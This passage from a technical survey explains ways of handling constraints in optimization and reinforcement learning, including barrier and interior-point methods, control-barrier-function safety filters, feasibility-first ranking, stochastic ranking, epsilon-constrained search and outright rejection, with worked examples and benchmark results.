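Every controller broke the limit, including those meant to treat it as hard. Some violation was unavoidable, because an episode could begin with the house outside the comfortable range and the system had no way to cool it. A violation can't be negative, so with a limit of zero the multiplier could rise but never fall, and it reached the cap of 100 in all ten runs. Ramirez and colleagues mention that a multiplier that keeps growing is often a sign that no solution meets the constraint.

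From then on, the multiplier was a fixed penalty of 100, a number the researchers had chosen. It did worse on comfort than a penalty of 100 from the start. Tuning may partly explain this, since Liebeskind and colleagues chose the multiplier learners' settings for low energy use, provided violations were no higher than with a simple baseline controller.

The last few violations also took the most energy to remove. The energy needed to avoid one more kelvin-hour of violation rose about a hundredfold between the looser settings and the strictest. Liebeskind and colleagues note that a limit above zero would let the multiplier settle, but such a limit would cap only the total violation and no longer require comfort at every step.

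## Barriers that repel the search from the limit

Penalties and multipliers worsen the objective when the search crosses the limit. A barrier adds a term to the objective that grows without bound as the search approaches the limit from the feasible side. If the barrier works as intended, every candidate along the way is feasible, so the search can stop at any time and return a usable answer.

### The logarithmic barrier

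For a constraint g(x) ≤ 0, the logarithmic barrier adds the term

−m·ln(−g(x)),

where −g(x) is the slack and m is a positive number, the barrier parameter. In the small problem, the search minimizes

(x − 2)² − m·ln(1 − x).

The barrier term rises slowly as the slack shrinks. At m = 0.1, it is about 0.23 when the slack is 0.1 and only about 1.4 when the slack is a millionth. But its slope, m divided by the slack, rises from 1 to 100,000 over the same range, and the slope holds the search back.

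The minimum is where this slope equals the slope of the objective. With s for the slack 1 − x, the condition is 2(1 + s) = m/s, which gives

s = (−1 + √(1 + 2m))/2.

| m | x | Slack | Objective above the true optimum | m divided by slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.366 | 0.866 | 2.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.098 | 2.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 2.01 |

As m shrinks, the solution approaches the correct answer, x = 1, from inside the allowed region. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) uses this convergence to turn a constrained form of the reinforcement-learning problem into an unconstrained one.

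### The central path and interior-point methods

As m shrinks, the solution follows a curve called the central path. The path starts well away from every limit, because the barrier dominates when m is large, and ends at the constrained solution.

Each point on the path also gives an estimate of each Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, which is m divided by the slack of constraint i. With these estimates, the point satisfies all the KKT conditions except complementary slackness, because λᵢ·gᵢ(x) is −m instead of zero. In the table, the estimate in the last column approaches the true multiplier, 2.

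For convex problems, this also shows how far the current point can be from the optimum:

1. Because the slopes balance, the point minimizes f(x) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(x).
2. With N constraints, each contributing −m, the value of that sum at the point is f(x) − N·m.
3. At the true solution, no gᵢ is positive, so the sum there is at most the best objective value, f*.
4. Therefore f(x) − N·m ≤ f*, and the point is within N·m of the optimum.

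With one constraint and m = 0.1, the objective can be at most 0.1 above the optimum, and in the small problem it is 0.098 above. With 50 constraints, m must be at most 0.002 to guarantee the same accuracy. The user can calculate this bound without knowing the optimum.

A basic interior-point method follows the path in steps:

1. Start from a point with slack in every constraint and a fairly large m.
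2. Minimize the objective plus the barrier terms, usually with Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature at the current point to estimate where the minimum is.
3. Stop if N·m is below the required accuracy.
4. Otherwise divide m by a fixed factor, such as 10, and return to step 2 from the point just found.

Starting with a tiny m would make the minimum hard to find, much as a huge quadratic penalty does. In the small problem, the curvature of the barrier at its minimum is about 44 at m = 0.1 and about 404 at m = 0.01. The method therefore starts each round from a point already close to the next minimum.

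Researchers developed barrier methods in the early 1960s and later largely dropped them for general problems. Interest returned in 1984, when Narendra Karmarkar published a fast interior-point method for linear programs. The older simplex method moves along the boundary from corner to corner, while an interior-point method approaches the best corner through the middle of the feasible set.

### Higher stakes and a narrower gap

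The slack on the central path is m divided by the multiplier estimate, so for small m it is roughly m divided by the shadow price. If the objective in the small problem becomes a(x − 2)², the shadow price rises to 2a and the slack shrinks to about m/(2a). The fixed penalty in the last column below is 2.5 per unit of violation, which is enough to enforce the constraint at a = 1, where the shadow price is 2.

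| Scale of the objective, a | x with a barrier, m = 0.1 | x with a fixed penalty of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.75 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 1.975 |

The penalty's slope never exceeds 2.5, so an objective steeper than that carries the search across the limit. The barrier's slope grows without bound near the limit, so at some distance from the limit it matches the objective's slope, however steep, and nobody needs to know the shadow price in advance.

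The slack still shrinks, from 0.048 to 0.001 in the table. If the limit had been set wrongly because of a measurement error and should have been 0.995, the search would have stayed within the true limit at a = 1 and exceeded it at a = 50. The slack depends only on the ratio of m to a, so raising m fiftyfold would restore it, but the user would have to notice that a had increased.

The barrier also rejects the distant candidate z outright, rather than gradually repelling the search. The logarithm of a negative slack is undefined, so the method treats the score as infinite, and even an objective value of −10 million couldn't offset it.

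### What a barrier needs

A search that starts outside the limit has no usable score to improve. Boyd and colleagues therefore assume Slater's condition, which requires a feasible point with slack in every inequality, and a solver may have to run a preliminary search to find one. *Handling of constraints in multiobjective blackbox optimization* (2022) points out that engineers don't always have a feasible point to start from. Its two-phase method first minimizes the violation alone, then turns to the objectives once it finds a feasible point. If the only feasible points lie exactly on the limit, as with x² ≤ 0, no preliminary search can find a point with slack.

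Computing a barrier also requires measuring the slack, but only for feasible candidates. A barrier would therefore work for the program with the 10-second cutoff, where a penalty proportional to the violation is impossible.

If the checker returns only a yes or a no, a barrier can't repel the search before it reaches the limit. The remaining option is the extreme barrier, the form of outright rejection that NOMAD uses. *Parallel versions of the mesh adaptive direct search algorithm* (2026) describes a current version that starts from a feasible point. *Direct-search methods in the year 2025* (2024) calls the extreme barrier possibly the most general way to enforce feasibility in direct-search methods.

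Steps must also be short enough not to jump over the barrier. From x = 0 with m = 0.01, the first full Newton step in the small problem goes to x = 1.985, far beyond the limit. A well-designed solver checks each new point and shortens the step if the point is infeasible. Halving the step once gives x = 0.9925, which is feasible and close to the solution.

If a program follows the slopes without checking the slack, the barrier can push the search further past the limit, because the barrier's slope, m/(1 − x), changes sign at x = 1. The search would then settle at about x = 2.005, slightly further from the limit than with no constraint.

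Random noise makes safe steps harder to choose. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) describes LB-SGD, a method by Usmanova and colleagues that keeps its candidates feasible with high probability when it can only measure the functions with noise. Besides the barrier, the guarantee requires a safe starting point, assumptions about how smooth the functions are, and rules for the step size and the number of samples.

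Belouadah and colleagues describe an earlier reinforcement-learning method, Interior-point Policy Optimization, that puts a logarithmic barrier on the average cost. The learner has to estimate this cost, and an unlucky sample can put the estimate above the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. A smaller barrier parameter represents the limit more accurately but makes the slope near it steeper.

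One solution is to replace the logarithm near the limit with a straight line. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) does this with an extended barrier that is logarithmic until the slack falls to 1/τ², then continues past the limit with a constant slope of τ. This gives every policy a finite score, but it also caps the slope at τ. With τ = 10, the search stops at x = 0.952 when a = 1, just as with the ordinary barrier at m = 0.1. When a = 50, it goes to x = 1.9, because beyond the limit the extended barrier is a fixed penalty of 10 per unit, far below the shadow price of 100.

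*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) trains language models with a relaxed barrier and gradually tightens it. This is meant to guide the model towards meeting the constraints without destabilizing it.

### Filters on individual actions

A robot trained with a barrier in its objective can still choose an unsafe action after training. Control barrier functions instead limit which actions it may carry out. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed them with cars in mind. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) lists later uses in drones, groups of robots and walking robots.

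The usual convention is to describe safety with a function h that is zero or positive in safe states, so h measures slack. At each step, the action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(current state),

where η is a number above 0 and at most 1. In continuous time, the equivalent rule limits how fast h may fall, and the permitted rate drops to zero at the limit.

Suppose h is a robot's distance from the edge of a platform and η is 0.1. At 2 meters from the edge, the robot may move up to 0.2 meters closer in the next step. At 0.5 meters, it may move only 0.05 meters closer. It keeps at least nine-tenths of its remaining distance at every step, so it never reaches the edge.

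A filter enforces the rule by changing the policy's proposed action as little as possible:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(current state),

where u is the action that the robot carries out. If the inequality is linear in u, this is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve at every step. At 2 meters from the edge, the filter leaves a proposed move of 0.15 meters unchanged and shortens a move of 0.5 meters to 0.2. The projection method that Chen and colleagues tested on buildings works on the same principle.

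This calculation does not depend on the reward. If the reward for approaching the edge rises a thousandfold, the policy may propose the longest possible move at every step, but the filter allows no more than before. Repeated moves can still bring the robot close to the edge. After 50 steps at the maximum allowed rate, it would be about a centimeter away.

The filter has to predict the next state, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that prediction is. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested two safety filters on simulated navigation tasks. One checked actions with simulated rollouts and had no violations. The other relied on an error-prone learned estimate and greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

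Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove that a filter designed for continuous time can let h fall slightly below zero when a robot moves in separate time steps, by an amount that vanishes as the steps get shorter. For example, the filter lets a robot at the edge of a circle with a radius of 1 meter move along the tangent, because that direction doesn't initially take it outside. A straight step of 10 centimeters puts the robot about 5 millimeters outside the circle, while a step of 1 centimeter puts it only 0.05 millimeters outside.

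Yang and colleagues also warn that a policy trained behind a filter may never learn the constraint, in which case the filter has to stay in place after training. They combine the filter with a safety reward during training so that the policy learns to propose safe actions. Their humanoid robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter.

### When no safe action exists

A filter can run out of safe actions. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 meters per second, and a filter with η = 0.1 checks its distance every tenth of a second. At 30 meters, the rule lets the car cover 3 meters before the next check. The car covers only 2, so the filter doesn't intervene. The filter first requires braking when the distance falls below 20 meters, but a car that can decelerate at 6 m/s² needs about 33 meters to stop.

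A better h would include the car's speed and make it brake earlier. With the simpler h, no available action satisfies the inequality, so the quadratic program has no solution. Designers often avoid this by adding a slack variable ξ ≥ 0, an amount by which the filter may miss the requirement:

minimize ½‖u − u_policy‖² + w·ξ² subject to h(next state) + ξ ≥ (1 − η)·h(current state).

The program now always has a solution, but the filter again uses a penalty, with a coefficient w that someone has to choose. Because the penalty is quadratic, the filter uses some slack whenever it corrects an action, even if a safe action exists. If one unit of action raises h by one unit and w is 10,000, the filter leaves 1/20,001 of the shortfall uncorrected. If one unit of action raises h by only 0.01, it leaves a third.

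Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, classify these methods from hard to soft. A filter without slack is hard as long as a safe action exists. A filter with slack is a hybrid, while multipliers and barrier terms in the reward are soft. Kushwaha and Biron recommend hard methods where a single violation, such as a collision, would be catastrophic, and soft ones for preferences or for exploration in simulation. In practice, they advise using soft terms in training and a hard filter in operation.

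According to their review, hard filters typically have violation rates at or near zero in operation, compared with 1 to 10 percent for barrier terms in the reward. They caution that the experiments used different tasks and measures. They also warn that slack can hide errors in the filter's predictive model.

### A test on six simulated tasks

The same researchers tested a filter with slack in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For each task, they fitted a model to 10,000 randomly generated transitions, measured its prediction errors on held-out data, and tightened the inequality by an allowance that covered 95 percent of those errors. The learner was SAC, with η = 0.9 and w = 10,000. The table gives the share of time steps beyond the limit after training, averaged over three runs.

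| Task and limit | No constraint | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart, cart position | 23.0% | 21.8% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Moving the cart along a path, cart position | 35.0% | 18.3% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Hovering a drone, minimum altitude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Flying a drone along a path, minimum altitude | 12.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
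| Walker, a two-legged robot, maximum speed | 77.8% | 13.1% | 3.3% | 37.0% |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot, maximum speed | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 82.8% |

The filter was the only method with no violations on the cart tasks, and it earned as much reward there as the unconstrained learner. But the results also include a separate safety cost, which makes the evidence less clear. On the balancing task, that cost was 9.6 both with the filter and without any constraint, but 3.2 with the fixed penalty. Kushwaha and Biron don't comment on the discrepancy.

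On Walker, a multiplier did much better than the filter. This seems to be mainly because the model couldn't predict the sudden changes in speed when a foot hits the ground. The allowance for prediction error was about 0.001 on the cart and drone tasks but 0.7 on Walker and 1.8 on HalfCheetah. Near the speed limit, the filter therefore required a larger correction than the robot's motors could deliver, and the slack variable absorbed the rest.

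Kushwaha and Biron also argue that any action satisfies the inequality once the robot is far enough over the limit, because the right-hand side becomes negative. This appears to be wrong. At −7.8, the lowest h they report for Walker, the rule requires the next h to be at least −0.08, so the robot would have to remove nearly all of its excess speed in one step.

Making the rule stricter didn't reliably make Walker safer. Lowering η reduces how much of its margin from the limit the robot may use in a step. In single runs, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 cut violations to 6.7 percent, but the filter overrode the policy in 85 percent of steps and the robot never learned to walk properly. Lowering it further to 0.5 made the rule impossible to satisfy at most steps, so the slack variable largely disabled the filter and violations rose to 84.5 percent.

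Testing earlier in training would have missed the problem. After 150,000 of the million steps, all three settings looked safe because Walker hadn't yet learned to move fast enough to break the limit.

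## Ranking feasible candidates first, and relaxing that rule

Penalties, multipliers and barriers all combine the objective and the constraint into one score. Feasibility-first ranking keeps them separate, so nobody has to choose how much to weight one against the other. Unlike a barrier, it also works when every candidate in the starting population is infeasible.

A search sometimes has to pass through infeasible candidates to reach the best feasible one, and a strict ranking discards them too early. Two later methods relax the ranking. Stochastic ranking ignores violations at random, and the ε-constrained method ignores small ones until late in the search.

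### Three rules for a tournament

Many evolutionary algorithms choose parents by tournament, which means drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed three rules for picking the winner:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
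3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

These rules don't require a penalty coefficient, because the coefficient's purpose is to put the violation on the same scale as the objective, and none of the rules uses both quantities.

Four candidates show the difference from a penalty. The objective is to be minimized, and the penalty is 10 per unit of violation.

| Candidate | Objective | Violation | Place under the three rules | Penalized score | Place under the penalty |
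|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 0.1 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| D | 12 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |

The penalty method ranks B first because B's violation adds a penalty of only 1 while lowering the objective by 4. Under the three rules, B ranks third and would stay there however low its objective value was.

A program can also implement the rules as a score. A feasible candidate's score is its objective value, and an infeasible candidate's score is the worst feasible objective value in the population plus the candidate's violation. Here the worst feasible value is 12, so B scores 12.1 and C scores 15.

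The constraints still need some scaling, because the third rule adds up their violations. Deb divides each constraint by its limit, so a stress of 31,500 psi against a limit of 30,000 counts as a violation of 0.05. A different scaling could change the order of two infeasible candidates, but it couldn't put either ahead of a feasible one.

The third rule also needs a checker that returns how much a candidate violates the constraints. But the search never needs the objective value of an infeasible candidate, which saves time if the objective is slow to compute. The rules suit any algorithm that works by comparing candidates, but gradient descent can't use them directly because a ranking has no gradient.

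### How the rules performed

Deb first compared the rules with Powell and Skolnick's method, which also never ranks an infeasible candidate ahead of a feasible one but includes the objective when comparing two infeasible ones. The test problem had two variables and a narrow, crescent-shaped feasible region that covered about 0.7 percent of the search space. The unconstrained optimum was outside this region.

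With a penalty coefficient of 1, Powell and Skolnick's method found no feasible candidate in 11 of 50 runs. In one of these, the population settled at an infeasible point with an objective value of 0.42, compared with 13.59 at the best feasible point. Ranking feasible candidates first has no effect when there are none, and the objective kept pulling the population away from the feasible crescent. The same algorithm with the three rules found feasible candidates in all 50 runs, and 29 runs came within 1 percent of the optimum.

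The results on the welded beam are harder to interpret. Deb's version of the problem has five constraints and a best-known cost of 2.38. Thirteen of 50 runs with a fixed penalty coefficient of 1 found no feasible design, and only three came within 10 percent of the best-known cost. With larger coefficients, every run found a feasible design, but most ended more than 50 percent above the best-known cost. With the three rules, 28 of 50 runs came within 1 percent of it, and longer runs with added mutation all came within 0.1 percent.

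But the penalty runs stored each dimension as ten binary digits, while the successful runs with the rules used real numbers and a different crossover. When Deb tried the rules with binary strings, the best design from 50 runs cost 3.82 and the median cost 8.90. On this problem, most of the improvement seems to have come from the change in representation.

The rules can also make a population too uniform. The first feasible candidate wins every tournament against an infeasible one, so its descendants may take over before the search has found any other feasible region. Deb countered this with niching, which lets two feasible candidates compete only if they are close together. On a problem with 38 constraints, all 50 runs with niching and mutation found a better solution than the best published one. The published solution had slack in every constraint, while the best new one had five active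 constraints.

Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello found the same weakness in many later algorithms that use the rules. They consider premature convergence the rules' main drawback and recommend keeping some infeasible candidates in the population.

### Too little penalty and too much

Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, looked at penalties in terms of the rankings they produce. In a population ordered by score, a change in the coefficient matters only if it makes two candidates switch places. A and B switch at a coefficient of

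(10 − 6)/0.1 = 40.

Below 40, B ranks ahead of A, and above 40 it ranks behind.

Every penalty coefficient below about 1.38 ranks the four candidates C, B, A, D, as if there were no constraint, which Runarsson and Yao call underpenalization. Every coefficient above 60 ranks them A, D, B, C, and the objective no longer improves any infeasible candidate's rank, which they call overpenalization. Feasibility-first ranking always produces this second order. Only coefficients between 1.38 and 60 balance the objective and the penalty.

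These thresholds apply to one population and can change in every generation. If the search finds a fifth candidate with an objective value of −988 and a violation of 0.2, a coefficient of 60 is no longer enough, and ranking the new candidate behind D would take a coefficient above 5,000. Feasibility-first ranking puts it between B and C without any adjustment.

A search may return an infeasible candidate if the penalty is too low, or a poor feasible one if it is too high. Runarsson and Yao expect dynamic penalties, which start low and rise, to work well when the constrained optimum is near the unconstrained one. If the two are far apart, the low early penalty leads the population away from the constrained optimum.

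### Stochastic ranking

Since the right coefficient is so hard to find, Runarsson and Yao control the balance directly. They choose a probability, Pf, of ignoring the violation when at least one of two candidates is infeasible. The ranking then works like a bubble sort, which orders a list by repeatedly comparing neighbors:

1. Put the candidates in random order.
2. Compare the first with the second, then whichever is now second with the third, and so on to the end of the list.
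3. If both candidates in a pair are feasible, compare their objective values.
4. Otherwise, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below Pf, compare the objective values. If not, compare the violations.
5. Swap the pair if the lower-placed candidate is better.
6. Repeat the sweep until one passes without a swap, or until there have been as many sweeps as candidates.

Suppose Pf is 0.45 and the random starting order is D, C, B, A. The first sweep could go like this:

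| Pair | Random number | Compared by | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and C | 0.30 | Objective | C, D, B, A |
| D and B | 0.80 | Violation | C, D, B, A |
| B and A | 0.60 | Violation | C, D, A, B |

C has by far the largest violation but ranks first after one sweep. Later sweeps give the others more chances to overtake it. A and D are both feasible, so A is always placed ahead of D when the two are compared.

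B and C each beat A in 45 percent of comparisons, although C's violation is 30 times as large as B's. The size of a violation matters only between two infeasible candidates, so B beats C 55 percent of the time. The size of the gain doesn't matter, so B would still beat A 45 percent of the time if B's objective value were minus a million.

With enough sweeps, a small bias in single comparisons has a large effect on the final order. Runarsson and Yao illustrate this with a simplified model of repeated, independent comparisons. In this model, a candidate with the best objective value and the largest violation wins only when the comparison ignores violations. Its chance of winning more than half of 200 comparisons is about 7 percent at Pf = 0.45 and about 22 percent at Pf = 0.475.

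### Thirteen benchmark problems

Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 problems, with 30 runs on each. They used an evolution strategy, an evolutionary algorithm that relies mainly on mutation. Each generation had 200 candidates, and the 30 highest-ranked became parents. Most runs lasted 1,750 generations, or 350,000 evaluations.

With Pf = 0.45, the search found the optimum in all 30 runs on six of the problems. It was less reliable on g02, where its best result was 0.8035 and its average was 0.782. Schoenauer and Michalewicz's boundary search had exceeded that average in every run, so a method designed around the formula for one boundary can still do better on that problem than a general method.

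Pf strongly affected how many candidates in the final population were feasible. At high values, the search had great difficulty finding any feasible candidates, except on g12, where the unconstrained optimum is feasible. The best results came from values slightly below one half.

The small step from 0.45 to 0.475 generally improved the best solutions, especially on g04 and g13, but on g10 only six of the 30 runs then found a feasible candidate.

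Setting Pf to zero gives the same order as the three tournament rules. Runarsson and Yao ran this version with the same evolution strategy, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ranking. Pf = 0 did about as well as Pf = 0.45 on seven problems and worse on the other six. Four of those six (g03, g05, g11 and g13) are the only problems of the 13 with equality constraints, and a fifth, g12, has a feasible set made up of 729 separate balls. This suggests that tolerating infeasible candidates helps most when the feasible set is extremely thin or in pieces. The sixth problem, g04, doesn't fit the pattern, since more than half of its search space is feasible.

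On g06, relaxing the ranking made the search less reliable. The search found the optimum in 20 of 30 runs with Pf = 0.45, but found it consistently with a slightly stricter setting of 0.425.

To check that the evolution strategy alone wasn't responsible for the good results, Runarsson and Yao combined it with Joines and Houck's rising penalty. When the penalty coefficient rose in proportion to the generation number, stochastic ranking's best, median, average and worst results were all better on ten of the 13 problems. When the coefficient rose with the square of the generation number, the penalty did better only on g02. The evolution strategy still mattered, since changing how quickly its mutation sizes adapted greatly improved the results on g10 with the same ranking method.

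### A tolerance that shrinks to zero

The ε-constrained method ignores violations according to their size instead of at random. Takahama and Sakai (2008), in *Constrained Optimization by ε Constrained Differential Evolution with Dynamic ε-Level Control*, compare two candidates as follows:

- If both violations are at most ε, or if they are equal, the better objective value wins.
- Otherwise, the smaller violation wins.

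At ε = 0, this is feasibility-first ranking. If ε is infinite, the constraint has no effect. With ε = 0.2, candidates A, B and D all count as feasible, so the order is B, A, D, C, the same as with a penalty of 10.

The ε tolerance stops behaving like a penalty when the gain from a violation increases. In the small problem, minimizing (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the best candidate for any ε up to 1 is x = 1 + ε. Multiplying the objective by five doesn't change this, although it did make a fixed penalty fail. The distant candidate z, with a violation of 1 and an objective value of −10, ranks below x = 1 whenever ε is below 1. The user sets the permitted violation directly through ε, and the search always uses as much of it as improves the objective.

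Takahama and Sakai then reduce ε during the search:

ε(t) = ε(0)·(1 − t/T)ᵖ until generation T, and zero afterwards.

They recommend setting ε(0) so that about a fifth of the starting population counts as feasible. Suppose ε(0) is 0.8, T is 2,500 and p is 2. By generation 1,250, ε has fallen to 0.2, so B still ranks first. Shortly after generation 1,600, it drops below 0.1, and B falls behind A and D.

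They also prove that if the objective and the violation are continuous, the best candidates at a series of shrinking tolerances lead to a solution of the original problem. The proof assumes that the search finds the true optimum at each tolerance, which an evolutionary algorithm can't guarantee.

Their algorithm is differential evolution. To create a new candidate, it takes the difference between two members of the population, multiplies it by a factor such as 0.7 and adds it to a third member. It then mixes the result with an existing candidate, and the mixture replaces that candidate if it wins the comparison.

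Takahama and Sakai tested two schedules on the four problems with equality constraints, with 25 runs each. One followed the formula above. The other skipped ahead whenever all but a few of the 40 candidates had violations below the current ε. Both found the same solutions in every run. When the second schedule allowed about five exceptions, it needed roughly half as many evaluations as the first on three of the problems and 24 percent fewer on the fourth, g05.

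With a slightly more aggressive schedule, which disregarded one more candidate, only 19 of 25 runs on g03 succeeded, and the successful runs needed 62 percent more evaluations on average. Takahama and Sakai think the tolerance shrank before the search could find the optimum. The method replaces the penalty coefficient with a schedule that also needs tuning.

### When infeasible candidates help

Suppose a search minimizes the objective (x − 2.5)², where x must lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and each step can change x by at most 0.3. The violation is the distance to the nearer interval. A strict search that starts in the first interval stops at x = 1, where the objective is 2.25. A further step towards the solution, to x = 1.3, lowers the objective to 1.44 but is infeasible, so it ranks below x = 1.

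With ε = 0.5, every point in the gap counts as feasible, and the search can cross to x = 2.5. With ε = 0.3, it stops at x = 1.3, because the next point that counts as feasible is at 1.7. The tolerance therefore has to suit the width of the gap, which the user may not know.

Infeasible candidates also help when the solution is on the constraint boundary. In the small problem, averaging the feasible parents x = 0.8 and x = 0.9 gives 0.85, which is further from the limit of 1 than 0.9 is. Averaging 0.9 and 1.1 gives 1. A population with members on both sides of the limit can approach it by crossover, but one with only feasible members has to rely on mutation.

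Equality constraints are harder still. Suppose x + y must equal 1 to within 0.0001. From a point exactly on that line, a random change of up to 0.01 in each variable leaves the allowed band about 99% of the time. Under strict ranking, nearly every new candidate then loses to its parent, even if it moved in a good direction along the line. Temporarily loosening the tolerance widens the band while the search finds the right part of it.

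### When they mislead

The same tolerance can lead a search into the wrong region. Suppose x must be at most 1 or at least 3. The objective to be minimized is zero at x = 2.4 and rises steadily on both sides, to 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 3. The best feasible point is x = 1.

If ε starts at 1, every point between the two regions counts as feasible, so the population gathers at 2.4. When ε falls below 0.6, 2.4 no longer counts as feasible, and the population moves right, towards the nearer region. Once ε is below about 0.38, the best point on the left is better than the best one on the right. But by then the gap is too wide to cross in small steps, so the search ends at x = 3. A strict search that started on the left would have found the correct answer.

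Here the unconstrained optimum is closer to the wrong region, as Runarsson and Yao describe for penalties that start low. A search might still recover if it can make large jumps or if it keeps some candidates in each region.

### Comparing the three methods

Takahama and Sakai compared their results on the four equality problems with those of stochastic ranking. Their method did better on g13, where its worst result was 0.0539, compared with 0.4388 for stochastic ranking. It also used fewer evaluations (200,000 rather than 350,000). But it used differential evolution, while stochastic ranking used an evolution strategy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tolerance from that of the algorithm.

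The 2006 competition on 24 benchmark problems raises the same difficulty. According to Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, Takahama and Sakai's version of the ε-constrained method had the best overall results. This version added a mutation that uses the slopes of the constraints to move an infeasible candidate to a feasible point, and it preserved the candidates closest to feasibility. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello knew of no study that had measured how much the slope information contributed to such algorithms' results. They also point out that the slopes have to be available, which rules out many simulators.

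Comparisons within a single algorithm show no consistent winner. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello describe one by Mallipeddi and colleagues that found no clear advantage for stochastic ranking over the three rules. In another, by Sun and Garibaldi, the three rules worked better. An algorithm modeled on bee colonies improved when its designers replaced the three rules with the ε-constrained method, but they also changed how it treated equality constraints at the same time. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a fixed penalty tuned separately for each problem did slightly better than the three rules, which needed no tuning.

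The relaxed methods tend to become strict towards the end of the search. The ε schedule is designed to do this, and Zhang and colleagues did much the same with stochastic ranking by lowering Pf during the search. If Pf stays at 0.45, an infeasible candidate can still rank first in the last generation, so Runarsson and Yao counted only feasible solutions in their results. This amounts to applying the strict rule once more at the end.

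### What strict priority prevents

Ranking feasible candidates first avoids the main weakness of a fixed penalty, because an infeasible candidate can never outrank a feasible one, however large a gain a stronger search finds.

Ranking feasible candidates first doesn't guarantee a feasible answer. If no candidate is feasible, the least infeasible one wins. On the problem with 38 constraints, Deb's algorithm with binary strings found nothing feasible in 9 of 50 runs. Ranking by total violation can also favor a bad compromise between constraints. A design that is 15 percent over its stress limit ranks ahead of one that is 10 percent over its limits on both stress and sag, even if excess stress is much more dangerous. A user who takes the top-ranked candidate without checking it could end up with an infeasible design or a bad compromise.

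The search also exploits any tolerance built into the definition of feasibility. The benchmark g11 is a simple example:

minimize x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² subject to x₂ = x₁².

The true minimum is 0.75, but the checker accepts any candidate for which x₂ and x₁² differ by at most 0.0001. The best choice is then x₂ = 0.5 and x₁² = 0.4999, with an objective value of 0.7499. Takahama and Sakai's search returned 0.74990000 in all 25 runs, so it used essentially the whole tolerance every time. On g03, where the goal is to maximize and the true maximum is 1, every run returned 1.0005001, which exceeds the maximum by about five times the tolerance. They give the tolerance as 0.001 in one place and 0.0001 in another, but only the smaller figure fits these results.

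A weaker search exploits the tolerance less reliably. On g05, the best result from stochastic ranking was slightly better than the true optimum, but its median result was worse. Takahama and Sakai's search beat the true optimum in every run.

This differs from a penalty because the excess can never be larger than the tolerance. If the objective in g11 were multiplied by 1,000, the difference between x₂ and x₁² would still be at most 0.0001. A smaller tolerance reduces the excess but leaves an even thinner band for the search to find. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello report that Zielinski and colleagues got competitive results from the three rules with tolerances between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁵.

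Whether an excess of 0.0001 matters depends on what it measures and how often it occurs. If an accounting system lets payments and receipts differ by up to $0.0001 per transaction, an optimizer that benefits from the difference can take $100 from a million transactions without breaking the rule.

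## Rejecting every violation outright

Outright rejection ignores the size of a violation, which feasibility-first ranking still uses to guide the search. As a result, effort goes into evaluating candidates that are thrown away and provide little information.

### Four forms of rejection

Suppose a search on the small problem has a parent at the limit, x = 1, and creates new candidates by adding a random change with a standard deviation of 0.1. Half of them exceed the limit. If the search discards these and redraws until it gets a feasible one, the candidates it keeps average 0.92. Redrawing therefore shifts new candidates away from the limit, even though the objective improves towards it.

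A search can also keep an infeasible candidate but give it the worst possible score, as the extreme barrier does. All infeasible candidates then tie, so selection is random if the whole population is infeasible. On the test problem g10, where 0.0010 percent of the search space is feasible, 200 random starting candidates have about a 0.2 percent chance of including a feasible one.

Masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, so it only works if they can be listed in advance. A game-playing policy typically scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces each forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. Language-model services use the same technique to make a model's output fit a required format.

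*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions. Masking one raises the probability of each of the other three to about 33 percent. If one of these earns a reward, the learning algorithm raises its score and lowers the scores of the other two. The gradient for the masked action is zero, so its score stays the same and the policy never learns that the action is forbidden.

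An override, such as a filter based on a control barrier function, replaces a proposed action that fails its check. The learner receives the result of the replacement action, which may make a dangerous proposal look like a success.

### The cost of finding a feasible candidate

If a share p of candidates is feasible, random search needs an average of 1/p draws to find each feasible one. At p = 1 percent, the average is 100 draws, but there is still a 37 percent chance that the first 100 all fail. On g02, where almost every point is feasible, rejection discards almost no draws. On g10, the average is 100,000 draws. If each check were a one-minute simulation, finding one feasible candidate would take about 69 days on average.

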